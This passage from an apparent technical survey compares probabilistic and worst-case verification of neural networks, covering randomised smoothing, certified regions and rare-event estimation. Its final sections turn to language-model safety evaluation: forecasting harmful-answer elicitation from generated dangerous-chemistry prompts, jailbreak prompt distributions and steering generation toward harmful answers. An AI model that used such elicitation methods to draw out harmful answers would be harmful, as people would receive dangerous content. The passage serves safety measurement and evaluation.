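Randomised smoothing turns a probability into a worst-case guarantee. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of each input, runs the network on them and returns the most common answer. The network combined with this vote is called the smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an adversary can move the input without changing the smoothed classifier's answer.

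Suppose that the network gives the most common answer to noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and any other answer with probability at most p_B. Then no change to x with a 2-norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With only two possible answers, the argument goes as follows:

1. An adversary shifts x by a vector δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
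2. The defender knows only that the network gives answer A on a fraction p_A of the original cloud. Of all networks that fit this description, the one that loses the most after the shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ.
3. For that network, the probability of answer A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. This is above one half, so that A still wins the vote, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

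Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible if p_A and p_B are all that the defender knows.

Steps 2 and 3 show that the expression in the isoperimetric inequality is an upper bound on the success of an adversary who moves before the noise arrives. The same expression is a lower bound on the success of an adversary who moves after seeing the noise. Both bounds are exact when the margin is linear, as in the running example, so the two adversaries do equally well there.

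Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues take the most common answer on 100 noisy copies of the input, then count how often it occurs on 100,000 fresh ones. From that count they compute a lower confidence bound on p_A. They set p_B to one minus this bound and report a radius if the bound exceeds one half.

Suppose the defender applies this to the running example at the point where all features are zero, with σ = 1, and treats the sign of the margin as the answer. If all 100,000 copies give a positive margin, p_A is at least 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.999931 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is Φ⁻¹(0.999931) = 3.8. The exact value, p_A = 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, would give a radius of 5, the true distance to the nearest violation.

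In smoothing, the probability p_A gives a valid worst-case guarantee because the defender generates the noise and so knows its distribution. The verifiers in earlier sections assume a distribution for noise that the environment produces. Because the smoothing defender chooses the distribution, the proof needs no assumptions about sensors or populations.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it gives no guarantee for the network deployed without the noise. Suppose the network gives the wrong answer to every input within 6.7 of x and the right answer elsewhere, as in the last row of the table of unsafe sets. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier is provably right everywhere within 5 of x, while the network alone is wrong at all of those points.

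The smoothed classifier must also vote again on each new input, usually with far fewer copies than certification uses. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary can shift an image until the vote is nearly tied, which can force an abstention even inside the certified radius.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, and within a radius of 3 for 12%. Within a radius of 0.5, an attack that changes all 150,528 values of an image equally can change each by only 0.0013, a third of one brightness level out of 256. The 49% is an average over test images, so it still depends on the data distribution, and an adversary who can choose the original photograph will pick one from the other 51%.

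### Randomised smoothing in 2025 and 2026

The radius formula of Cohen and colleagues is still used, and *Position* (2025) describes this type of derivation as the best-performing one known. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) reports that researchers have extended smoothing from small changes in pixel values to rotations, changes to a few discrete features, poisoned training data and systems of several learning agents.

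The amount of computation is a persistent problem, since each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network near each input by a linear function and computes how the noise passes through it. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation. Its comparison of older methods also shows how much smoothing depends on training. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time, those methods certified at most 12.8% of images at a 1-norm radius of 0.5 if the network had not trained on noisy images, and up to 69.8% if it had.

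*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because a certificate can be wrong, typically with a probability below 0.1%. For models with billions of parameters, it offers certificates that have no sampling error because they rely on a limit on how fast the network's output can change. The 0.1% matters if an adversary can submit many inputs, since 1,000 of them could produce one wrong certificate on average. But reducing this risk takes less computation than the paper suggests. When all noisy copies agree, the number needed for a given radius is proportional to ln(1/α), where α is the probability of a wrong certificate, so lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies.

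*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also applies smoothing, in this case to a system that flags malicious network traffic and faces real attackers. In every experiment, the share of inputs that survived test attacks was higher than the certified share, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a conservative confidence bound from only 200 samples. The gap may also be partly due to the attacks being designed against a different model, and to the survival rate counting only inputs that the system originally classified correctly, while the certified share counted all inputs.

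The full title of *Position* says that certified robustness "Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security". One reason is that a certificate for changes that are small in the 2-norm covers only adversaries who make such changes. It doesn't cover someone who puts a large sticker on a road sign.

### Is a violation probability the right goal for safety?

Supporters of probabilistic robustness want a network to be right for most perturbations of an input instead of all of them. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that this suits safety better than worst-case robustness does, because many systems face random faults and no opponent. He associates worst-case robustness with security and malicious settings. Safety engineers already work with failure rates, such as the probability that a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown fails when needed. Standards such as IEC 61508 for industrial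 systems limit these rates, and knowing that a failing input exists is not enough to determine whether a system meets the limits.

Worst-case tests can also rank networks poorly. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, point out that formal verifiers treat a single bad input, such as a one-pixel change, the same as a large unsafe region. For training, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly proposes robustness to most perturbations as a middle way between ordinary training, which is accurate but brittle, and adversarial training, which is robust but conservative.

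The comparison by Zhang and colleagues appears to weaken the case for separate methods. Adversarial training gave better results in noise than training aimed at noise, so they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for the latter. But their noise figures leave out images that the network gets wrong without noise, and adversarial training produces more of those. Multiplying the noise figures by the accuracy without noise changes the ranking:

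| Training | Correct in noise of ±0.03, out of all images | Correct in noise of ±0.12, out of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 79.5% |

For small noise and no opponent, adversarial training costs about ten percentage points. For large noise, it is the best of the three.

The opposing view is that any system open to the public will meet adversaries. Ford and colleagues write that in adversarial settings "errors on corrupted images already imply that our models are not secure". People who profit from the mistakes of a spam filter or a public website will search for the unsafe set instead of drawing inputs from P. Backup systems may not help either. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 cases fail together once in 100 million, but that calculation doesn't apply if an adversary can trigger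 both failures at once.

Zhao requires the perturbation distribution to match the conditions in which the system operates, so the assumed input distribution includes the claim that no one attacks the system. Attacks, like other distribution shifts, change small violation probabilities the most, proportionally. In the running example, one successful attack per 3.5 million inputs is enough to double the figure. The operators of a sealed industrial controller might justify so small a figure if they can show that nobody else can influence its sensors. For a camera on a public road, one attacked image in 3.5 million is hard to rule out.

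## How do probabilistic bounds relate to worst-case bounds over a set?

If we know only that every input lies in a set S, the ambiguity set contains every distribution on S, including those that put all their probability on a single point. If S contains an unsafe input, one of these distributions always produces it, so the largest violation probability is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Finding the largest violation probability is therefore the same problem as worst-case verification over S.

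*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making with uncertain distributions, states that for any loss function, the largest average loss over all distributions on S equals the largest loss at any single point of S. The result above is the special case where the loss is 1 for unsafe inputs and 0 for safe ones. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that if the ambiguity set, the set of distributions considered, has only one member, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a known distribution.

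### How much each piece of information helps

The running example shows what lies between the extremes. Suppose each of the 100 features lies between −10 and 10. A standard Gaussian feature leaves this range with probability about 10⁻²³, so the earlier figures still apply. Each row of the table adds information to the row above. This removes distributions from the set, so the maximum cannot increase.

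| What we know about the 100 features | Largest violation probability |
|---|---|
| Range | 100% |
| Range and mean | 95% |
| Range, mean and variance | 80% |
| Gaussian marginals | about 70% |
| Gaussian marginals, no correlation between any pair | between 0.11% and 3.8% |
| Gaussian marginals and independence (the full distribution) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The 95% comes from Markov's inequality. The features add up to at most 1,000 and their sum averages 0, so 1,000 minus the sum is never negative and averages 1,000. The probability that it reaches 1,050, which means the sum is −50 or less, is therefore at most 1,000/1,050, or about 95%. This maximum is reached when all features are equal, taking the value −0.5 with probability 20/21 and 10 with probability 1/21. P-boxes and uncertain copulas describe knowledge that falls between the cases in the table's rows.

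Most of the reduction comes from information about how the features depend on each other, but knowing that they are independent doesn't help much without knowing their marginals. If we know only that the features are independent, with mean 0 and the same range, each could be −10 or 10 with equal probability, and the violation probability would be 31%.

*Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2013) explains why these worst distributions look so artificial. If we know n constraints on averages, the worst distribution needs at most n + 1 points. Knowing only a range gives no such constraints, so one point is enough. Knowing the mean of the sum gives one constraint, and the worst distribution of the sum has two points, −50 and 1,000. For independent inputs, *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) shows that we can limit the search to products of such finite distributions, like the coin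 tosses above.

### From a certified set to a probability

The link also runs the other way. If a worst-case verifier proves that S contains no unsafe input, every unsafe input lies outside S. For any input distribution Q,

Q(U) ≤ 1 − Q(S).

This holds regardless of Q's shape or how its features depend on each other. It is the inequality for truncated distributions from the section on tails, with a violation probability of zero inside the region.

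When S is a box, the marginals alone bound the probability that an input falls outside it. An input is outside only if at least one feature leaves its interval, so this probability is at most the sum of the probabilities that each feature does. On ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4, the tested networks are provably safe when all five features are within ±3 standard deviations. With Gaussian marginals, the violation probability is therefore at most 5 × 0.27% = 1.35% under any dependence, and the bound is 1.34% if the features are independent. Heavier tails matter more than dependence here, since the bound rises to about 7% if the marginals are Student t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variances.

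Many methods use the inequality by first choosing a set S that contains the input with probability at least 1 − ε, then solving the worst-case problem on S. Fazlyab and colleagues do this with ellipsoids. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* lists other ways to choose S, based either on assumptions such as independent features with light tails or on samples of the input.

The resulting bound can be very weak. In the running example, the largest safe box centred on zero lets each feature range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the largest safe ball has radius 5.

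| Certified region | Gaussian probability inside | Bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Box, ±0.5 in every feature | 2 × 10⁻⁴² | practically 100% |
| Ball of radius 5 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | practically 100% |
| All inputs whose features add up to at least −50 | 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Every point in all three regions is safe. The box and the ball contain almost no probability because they limit movement in all 100 directions, as the ellipsoids of Fazlyab and colleagues do. The third region has the same shape as the safe set, and its bound is exact.

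### Many certified regions instead of one

The safe set of a real network has no such simple shape, but a verifier can cover much of it with many smaller regions, as the region-splitting algorithm in the first section does. If R₁, …, Rₘ are certified regions that don't overlap,

Q(U) ≤ 1 − Q(R₁) − … − Q(Rₘ).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, use polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides, instead of boxes. Their method works as follows:

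1. Linear bound propagation gives a linear function that never exceeds the margin anywhere in a box.
2. The part of the box where this function is zero or more is a certified polytope. A method that certifies only whole boxes would leave the entire box undecided if the function were negative at even one corner.
3. The algorithm splits the box, either along an input feature or by the sign of the sum entering a neuron, and repeats the first two steps on each part.

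In the running example, the linear function equals the margin, so one step is enough. Starting from a box of ±6.5 standard deviations, the method certifies a single polytope, and the probability outside it is 2.95 × 10⁻⁷. However, the probability of a general polytope is harder to compute than that of a box. Zhang and colleagues measure volume, so their guarantees give the share of an input region that satisfies the property.

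### Using the same regions for a new distribution

A proof that a region is safe does not depend on the input distribution, so it still holds if the distribution changes from P to Q. Adding up the probabilities of the same regions under Q gives a sound bound for Q, with no need to analyse the network again.

For example, the one-input margin g(x) = 1.5 + x − ReLU(x) is negative when x is below −1.5. Suppose a verifier stopped after proving the interval from −1.4 to 4 safe and the interval from −4 to −1.6 unsafe, leaving inputs between −1.6 and −1.4 undecided and those beyond ±4 unanalysed. The table applies these regions to three Gaussians with standard deviation 1.

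| Mean of x | Guaranteed interval | True violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original assumption) | 5.5% to 8.1% | 6.7% |
| −1 | 27% to 34% | 31% |
| −4 | 49% to 99.5% | 99.4% |

Every interval contains the true value, but the intervals widen as the new distribution puts more probability in regions the verifier didn't cover. In the last row, half of the inputs lie below −4. The verifier could narrow the interval by splitting further under the new distribution, while keeping everything it had already proved.

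This bound has a major advantage over the bounds for distribution shift because it uses Q itself instead of allowing for every distribution near P. However, computing it requires knowing Q and having saved the regions as well as the totals. If we can only sample from Q, counting the samples that fall inside the regions gives a valid bound with a confidence level, but running the network on the same samples would usually be as easy and more accurate.

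The certified regions also bound an adversary's chance of causing a violation. If the adversary can move an input by up to r, the attack fails whenever every point within r of that input is certified. The chance of success is therefore at most the probability that an input falls outside the certified regions or within r of their edge. In the running example, if the certified regions are the exact safe set, this bound is Φ(r − 5), which equals the success rate in the previous section.

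### Results on ACAS Xu and a rocket lander

How well region splitting works in practice depends on how much probability the regions can cover. Li and colleagues cut boxes with regression trees and compared their method with ProbStar on property 2 of ACAS Xu with Gaussian inputs. They report safe probabilities, which the table converts to violation probabilities for four of their nine networks.

| Network | Li and colleagues | Time | ProbStar, as run by Li and colleagues | Time |
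|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 1.5% | 47 s | 0.28% to 6.6% | 316 s |
| 2-2 | 0.8% to 7.6% | 241 s | 2.0% to 10.7% | 430 s |
| 3-1 | 2.8% to 7.7% | 190 s | 3.1% to 8.6% | 274 s |
| 3-7 | 0.01% to 7.6% | 386 s | 0.2% to 8.8% | 465 s |

On all nine networks, the regression-tree method gave a narrower interval and a lower upper bound in less time. The upper bound matters most to someone who wants to show that violations are rare. The times aren't directly comparable, because the regression-tree method ran on a graphics processor, which ProbStar can't use. The 0.28% is probably a mistake, since the published ProbStar lower bound for this network is about 1,000 times smaller and the exact version of ProbStar estimates the violation probability at 0.0019%.

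ProbStar's upper bounds here are about 1.3 percentage points higher than its published ones, which matches the 1.34% of probability outside a box of ±3 standard deviations. If the regression-tree method started from the same box, as its results suggest, about 1.3 points of its 1.5-point interval for network 1-6 come from the probability outside it, and only about 0.2 points come from undecided boxes.

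A basic form of box splitting, which always halves the longest side, ran for two hours on each of the nine networks without meeting the stopping condition. Li and colleagues give no intervals for those runs, although box splitting can produce one at any time. Boetius and colleagues reported one after ten seconds.

The other benchmark is a network that controls the landing of a simulated rocket. It has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Its two properties, one for each direction of tilt, require the network to use at least one thruster to correct the lean when the rocket is tilted between 6 and 20 degrees to one side and still turning that way. Li and colleagues report only the width of each interval.

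| Network and property | Width, Li and colleagues | Time | Width, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 0, property 1 | 65 points | 34 s | 72 points | 141 s |
| Network 0, property 2 | 27 points | 24 s | 83 points | 225 s |
| Network 1, property 1 | 23 points | 19 s | 55 points | 225 s |
| Network 1, property 2 | 8 points | 13 s | 36 points | 117 s |

The new method is clearly better, but an interval 65 percentage points wide is of little use for a safety claim. On this benchmark, the method stopped refining a box once its probability fell below 10⁻³, a limit 100 times coarser than the one for ACAS Xu. The undecided boxes held 65% of the probability in total, so at least 600 such boxes remained. The runs were short, so a finer limit would probably narrow the intervals, though the method would have to process many more boxes.

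Most of the improvement comes from the rule for choosing cuts. For the rocket, the average width was about 92 points when Li and colleagues always cut the longest side and about 25 with the sample-guided rule. Changing how they drew the samples made much less difference. Before the comparison, they tried 250 combinations of settings on network 1-6 of ACAS Xu, and the reported times don't include this search. Their lead over ProbStar is also largest on that network, so the other eight are a fairer test.

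Li and colleagues point out that bound propagation takes up much of the running time and that, in the worst case, the number of boxes still grows quickly with the number of inputs. They also observe that a box that barely touches the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs can need many cuts. The polytopes of Zhang and colleagues might help with such boxes, since one sloping side can cut off the unsafe corner.

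### Listing the safe regions

Some methods look for the regions themselves instead of a probability. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, define the task as finding every safe input in a given domain. This is at least as hard as measuring the total size of the safe set, so they approximate the answer with ε-ProVe, the method mentioned in the first section.

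ε-ProVe draws 3,500 random points from a box. If all of them are safe, it lists the box as safe, and if all are unsafe, it lists the box as unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on both halves, down to a minimum size. The guarantee is statistical. With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of any listed safe box is unsafe, for up to 10,000 boxes at once.

| Network | Safe boxes listed | Share of volume listed as safe | Time | Share from another method |
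|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact, 234 minutes) |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (1 million samples) |
| ACAS Xu 2-1, property 2 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (1 million samples) |
| ACAS Xu 3-3, property 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% (1 million samples) |

ε-ProVe is fast because it never computes bounds over a region, but its regions don't carry over to a new distribution. The 0.5% is a share of volume, so it describes inputs drawn uniformly from the box. A different distribution could put all the probability of the box on the unsafe 0.5%. If the density of Q inside the box is at most M times the uniform density, the unsafe share is at most M × 0.5%, which is no limit at all once M reaches 200. For the ACAS Xu network 3-3, Marzari and colleagues used a formal verifier to confirm that the whole domain is safe, and that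 result holds for any distribution on the domain.

A verifier could use ε-ProVe to find candidate boxes quickly, then try to verify them with bound propagation. Any boxes that it couldn't verify would need to be split further.

Provable methods have been limited to networks of modest size. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the polytope method to convolutional networks, the standard design for images. The paper applies the method to images partly obscured by stickers or lighting, and estimates the proportion of inputs that still satisfy the specification. That proportion is informative about accidental marks, but not about stickers that an attacker designs.

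Certified safe regions also narrow down where violations could be, because any violation must lie outside them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses regions that cover the violations to train networks that certify the safety of control systems. These regions may include some safe states, which only waste samples because the training procedure checks every sampled state exactly before using it. If the regions left out some violations, those violations would go uncorrected.

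### Does zero probability mean that no counterexample exists?

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring the probability of a violation instead of asking whether one exists. They write that a probability of exactly zero "corresponds to the classical notion of a formally verifiable network". One direction is always true. If a verifier proves that a set contains no violation, every distribution on that set has a violation probability of zero. The reverse needs three conditions:

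1. The margin is a continuous function of the input, as it is for ReLU networks.
2. A violation means a margin strictly below zero, so the unsafe set is open.
3. The distribution has positive density throughout the region, for instance because it is uniform over a box.

Suppose these conditions hold and some input x₀ in the box is unsafe, so its margin is negative. By continuity, the margin is also negative for all inputs close enough to x₀. The inputs in the box that are this close have positive volume, and therefore positive probability. So if the violation probability is zero, the box contains no unsafe inputs.

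Counterexamples may lie on a set of probability zero, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge. They count a violation when a property function s(x) is zero or more, so their unsafe set includes its boundary. A small ReLU network can compute s(x) = −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals −|x|. This reaches zero only at x = 0, so a worst-case verifier would report a counterexample there, while the violation probability for a uniform x between −1 and 1 is zero. A network with a step function can also fail at a single isolated input. If the distribution comes from an image generator, failures on images it can't produce have probability zero, however many there are.

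In practice, their method doesn't compute an exact zero either. It estimates very small probabilities by multi-level splitting:

1. It draws 10,000 inputs and keeps the 10% closest to a violation.
2. It copies these back up to 10,000 and moves each copy 1,000 times at random, rejecting moves that take it further from a violation than the cutoff.
3. It repeats both steps until the cutoff reaches a violation, then multiplies the fractions kept.

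In the running example, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, so the method needs six rounds of moves, or about 60 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 350 million runs to observe 100 violations. The method's advantage grows for rarer events, because each factor of ten adds only one round. If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the method stops and returns zero.

Webb and colleagues compared their method with formal verification on 500 properties of a six-input network that predicts car collisions. Formal verifiers had found that 172 of the properties could be violated. The method found a counterexample for all 172 and reported a violation probability of zero for the other 328, while plain sampling with 10 billion samples missed eight of the rarest violations. A reported zero doesn't by itself prove that no violation exists, so the method can only give an upper bound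 on the share of robust inputs, while formal verification gives a lower bound. In a test on 50 images of digits, the upper bound was the share of images for which the method found no violation, and the lower bound was the share with a worst-case certificate.

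## What input distribution do such results assume for language models?

For a language model, the input x is the prompt a user types, represented as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody has a formula for the probability of a real prompt, and there is no physical noise to model. Counting past prompts doesn't work either, because it assigns zero probability to nearly every new one. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, as in some of the experiments below, there are about 7 × 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token sequences. People also change what they type once they learn how the model responds.

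A second language model could supply a formula for the input distribution, because it gives every sequence a probability. But as with image generators, nobody has shown that such a model matches real prompts, especially rare ones. Researchers therefore work with prompts they can define. They draw tokens at random, have a model write the prompts, sample from a chosen collection, or fix one prompt and study only the randomness in the answer.

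### Uniformly random sequences

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the verifiers in earlier sections. It proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each network reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has a single attention head, which sets how much weight each input position receives. The input distribution is uniform, so for K = 4 all 64⁴ (16.8 million) lists are equally likely.

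Running a network on every list gives its exact accuracy. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks compute their answers, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. One proof uses the network's structure as follows:

1. Take any list and note its largest number and its last number.
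2. Consider the simpler lists that have the same largest and last numbers, use only numbers from the original list, and contain at most one other distinct number.
3. If the network is right on all the simpler lists, it is provably right on the original.
4. The proof therefore only has to check the simpler lists. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

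The table gives averages over 151 networks for each K. Beyond K = 4, the true accuracy is an estimate from sampling.

| K | True accuracy | Operations to test every list | Accuracy proved by the cubic proof | Operations | Accuracy proved by a faster proof | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.92% | 10¹⁴ | 95.3% | 3 × 10⁷ | 70.2% | 2 × 10⁶ |
| 5 | 99.90% | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 94.1% | 7 × 10⁷ | 70.5% | 4 × 10⁶ |
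| 10 | 99.88% | 8 × 10²⁵ | 91.4% | 3 × 10⁸ | 67.4% | 8 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 99.5% | 4 × 10⁴⁴ | 88.4% | 5 × 10⁸ | 56.1% | 2 × 10⁷ |

For K = 20, the cubic proof took under two minutes, while testing every list would take about 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The faster proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation of small errors a key obstacle to compact proofs.

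For K = 4, the cubic proof bounds the violation probability at 4.7%, about 60 times the true value of 0.08%. The bound depends heavily on the uniform distribution. If users only sent lists of numbers below 16, each of those lists would be 256 times as likely as assumed, and multiplying 4.7% by 256 gives more than 100%, which is no bound at all. Gross and colleagues point out that their method can assign new probabilities to the cases it has already checked, as with the certified regions in the previous section, but warn that the result may be poor if the new distribution is far from uniform. Small numbers are a plausible weak point, because the networks copy numbers up to about 6 less reliably. Lists containing only such numbers occur about once in 7,000 uniform draws.

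Later work has tried to automate these proofs for networks that produce text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations (internal values) of all layers with one shared set of features. The aim is to prove that the model predicts its training text well, so the input distribution is a fixed dataset. The proof bounds the error layer by layer:

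error after layer l ≤ K_l × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l,

where K_l limits how much layer l can magnify a difference in its input. On small models that write children's stories, the bounds were informative for single layers of one type but not for a whole model.

### Independently drawn tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, try to estimate very small violation probabilities without proving anything about them. They study transformers with one, two and four layers on random prompts, and a violation occurs when the model ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next.

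They define eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code, English and Spanish. In each one, they draw every token independently. The English distribution uses the word frequencies of real English but produces text such as "is invent School not found from cm".

For each model and distribution, they ran the model on 4.3 billion random prompts to measure token probabilities, then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The rarest of these would appear only about four times each in that many prompts, so their measured probabilities are rough. The estimation methods could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the target tokens even once.

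**Importance sampling** draws prompts from a different distribution q that makes violations more common, and weights each violation by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change. In the running example, q could give every feature a mean of −0.5, so about half of all draws are violations. About 570 draws would then estimate the violation probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to within about 10%, while plain sampling would need 350 million. Wu and Hilton choose q using the model's gradients to find tokens that make the target more likely. The weights require p(x), the exact probability of each prompt, which is easy to compute for independent tokens but unknown for real prompts.

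**Activation extrapolation** fits a distribution to the model's internal values and uses its tail to estimate the probability of the rare event. The better of two versions, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, producing 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,000 recorded ones. This assumes that the uncorrelated parts are independent, which can be false, as the section on dependence showed.

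Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates for all three model sizes. QLD came second, and a simple Gaussian fit was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Wu and Hilton still see a use for activation extrapolation, because importance sampling must find prompts that cause the violation. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding a prompt with a given output would be infeasible, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

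All of these results are estimates with no guaranteed bound on their error. Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single run that finds no violation gives an estimate of zero. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) drops that rescaling but keeps the same models and distributions. Without the rescaling, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. The paper's own method applies the multi-level splitting of Webb and colleagues to activations instead of inputs. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method had a lower error than QLD on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. QLD could do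 better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate.

The new method must also assume a distribution, in its case for the activations. During tuning, a Gaussian typically gave five times the error of a heavier-tailed Student t distribution. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates, mostly for the hexadecimal prompts, to tails that still had the wrong shape. They also acknowledge that their fitted distribution treats the activation coordinates as independent.

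### From evaluation to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use prompts that look more like real ones. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. For each prompt, they computed the elicitation probability, the probability p that the tested model gives a particular harmful answer. The forecast then works as follows:

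1. Compute p for a small evaluation set, for example 900 prompts.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score, and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 90,000 to predict the highest p among 90,000 prompts.

Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but the fit has to be checked against the data. Forecasts from 900 evaluation prompts to 90,000 deployment prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, with evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders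 of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer in n prompts, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). That probability can be high even if no single prompt looks dangerous. For 500,000 prompts, each with p = 10⁻⁵, it is more than 99%.

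The accuracy figures apply only if the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which Jones and colleagues assume explicitly. They ensured this in their tests by splitting one pool of generated prompts in two. The tests therefore show how well the method extrapolates to more prompts, not to a different distribution. Suppose one deployment prompt in 10,000 uses a new attack that works half the time. A representative evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the fitted line would not account for the attack. At a billion prompts a day, the attack would succeed 50,000 times daily.

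### Fixed prompts and sampled collections

Several papers from 2026, including *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid choosing a prompt distribution by fixing the prompt. The only randomness left is in the model's answer, whose distribution the model defines exactly. The second paper reports a separate estimate for each prompt. For one story that begins "Ben and Tom are friends", plain sampling put the probability of the rare event at 9.06 × 10⁻⁵.

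*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to give guaranteed bounds, rather than estimates, on the probability of a harmful answer. Plain sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero because harmful answers are rare in models trained to avoid them. The paper instead steers generation towards harmful answers, which raises the lower bound while keeping it rigorous.

These methods study whole answers, which removes one limit of Wu and Hilton's experiments. But a result for one prompt, like a noise model around one image, leaves out how often such inputs occur. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) acknowledges that the risk in deployment may be an average over many prompts, and fixes the prompt to isolate the problem of finding rare answers.

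Other researchers sample prompts from distributions they wrote themselves. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of requiring a safe response to at least 99% of prompts drawn from a "distribution of harm-eliciting" prompts. By the earlier table, 299 prompts without a failure would support that claim at 95% confidence. *BEAVER* (2025) draws 300 prompts per task and computes guaranteed bounds for each. For each of five models, it finds with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in its privacy distribution are risky. The true share could be higher because the method counts undecided prompts as not risky.

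Such a distribution may include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that grade the output of other models, in one case on a dataset of only jailbreak attempts. Each certificate covers one combination of prompt distribution, text-generating model and sampling settings, and changing any of these requires a new calculation on a new labelled sample. A certificate for known jailbreaks therefore doesn't cover new ones invented in response to the model.

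### What these results say about deployment

A violation probability computed for independent tokens is a very poor guide to how often real prompts cause violations. If each token in a real prompt is ten times as likely given the tokens before it as it is overall, a 25-token prompt is 10²⁵ times as likely in use as under independent draws. With a density ratio that large, even a violation probability of 10⁻⁹ is uninformative.

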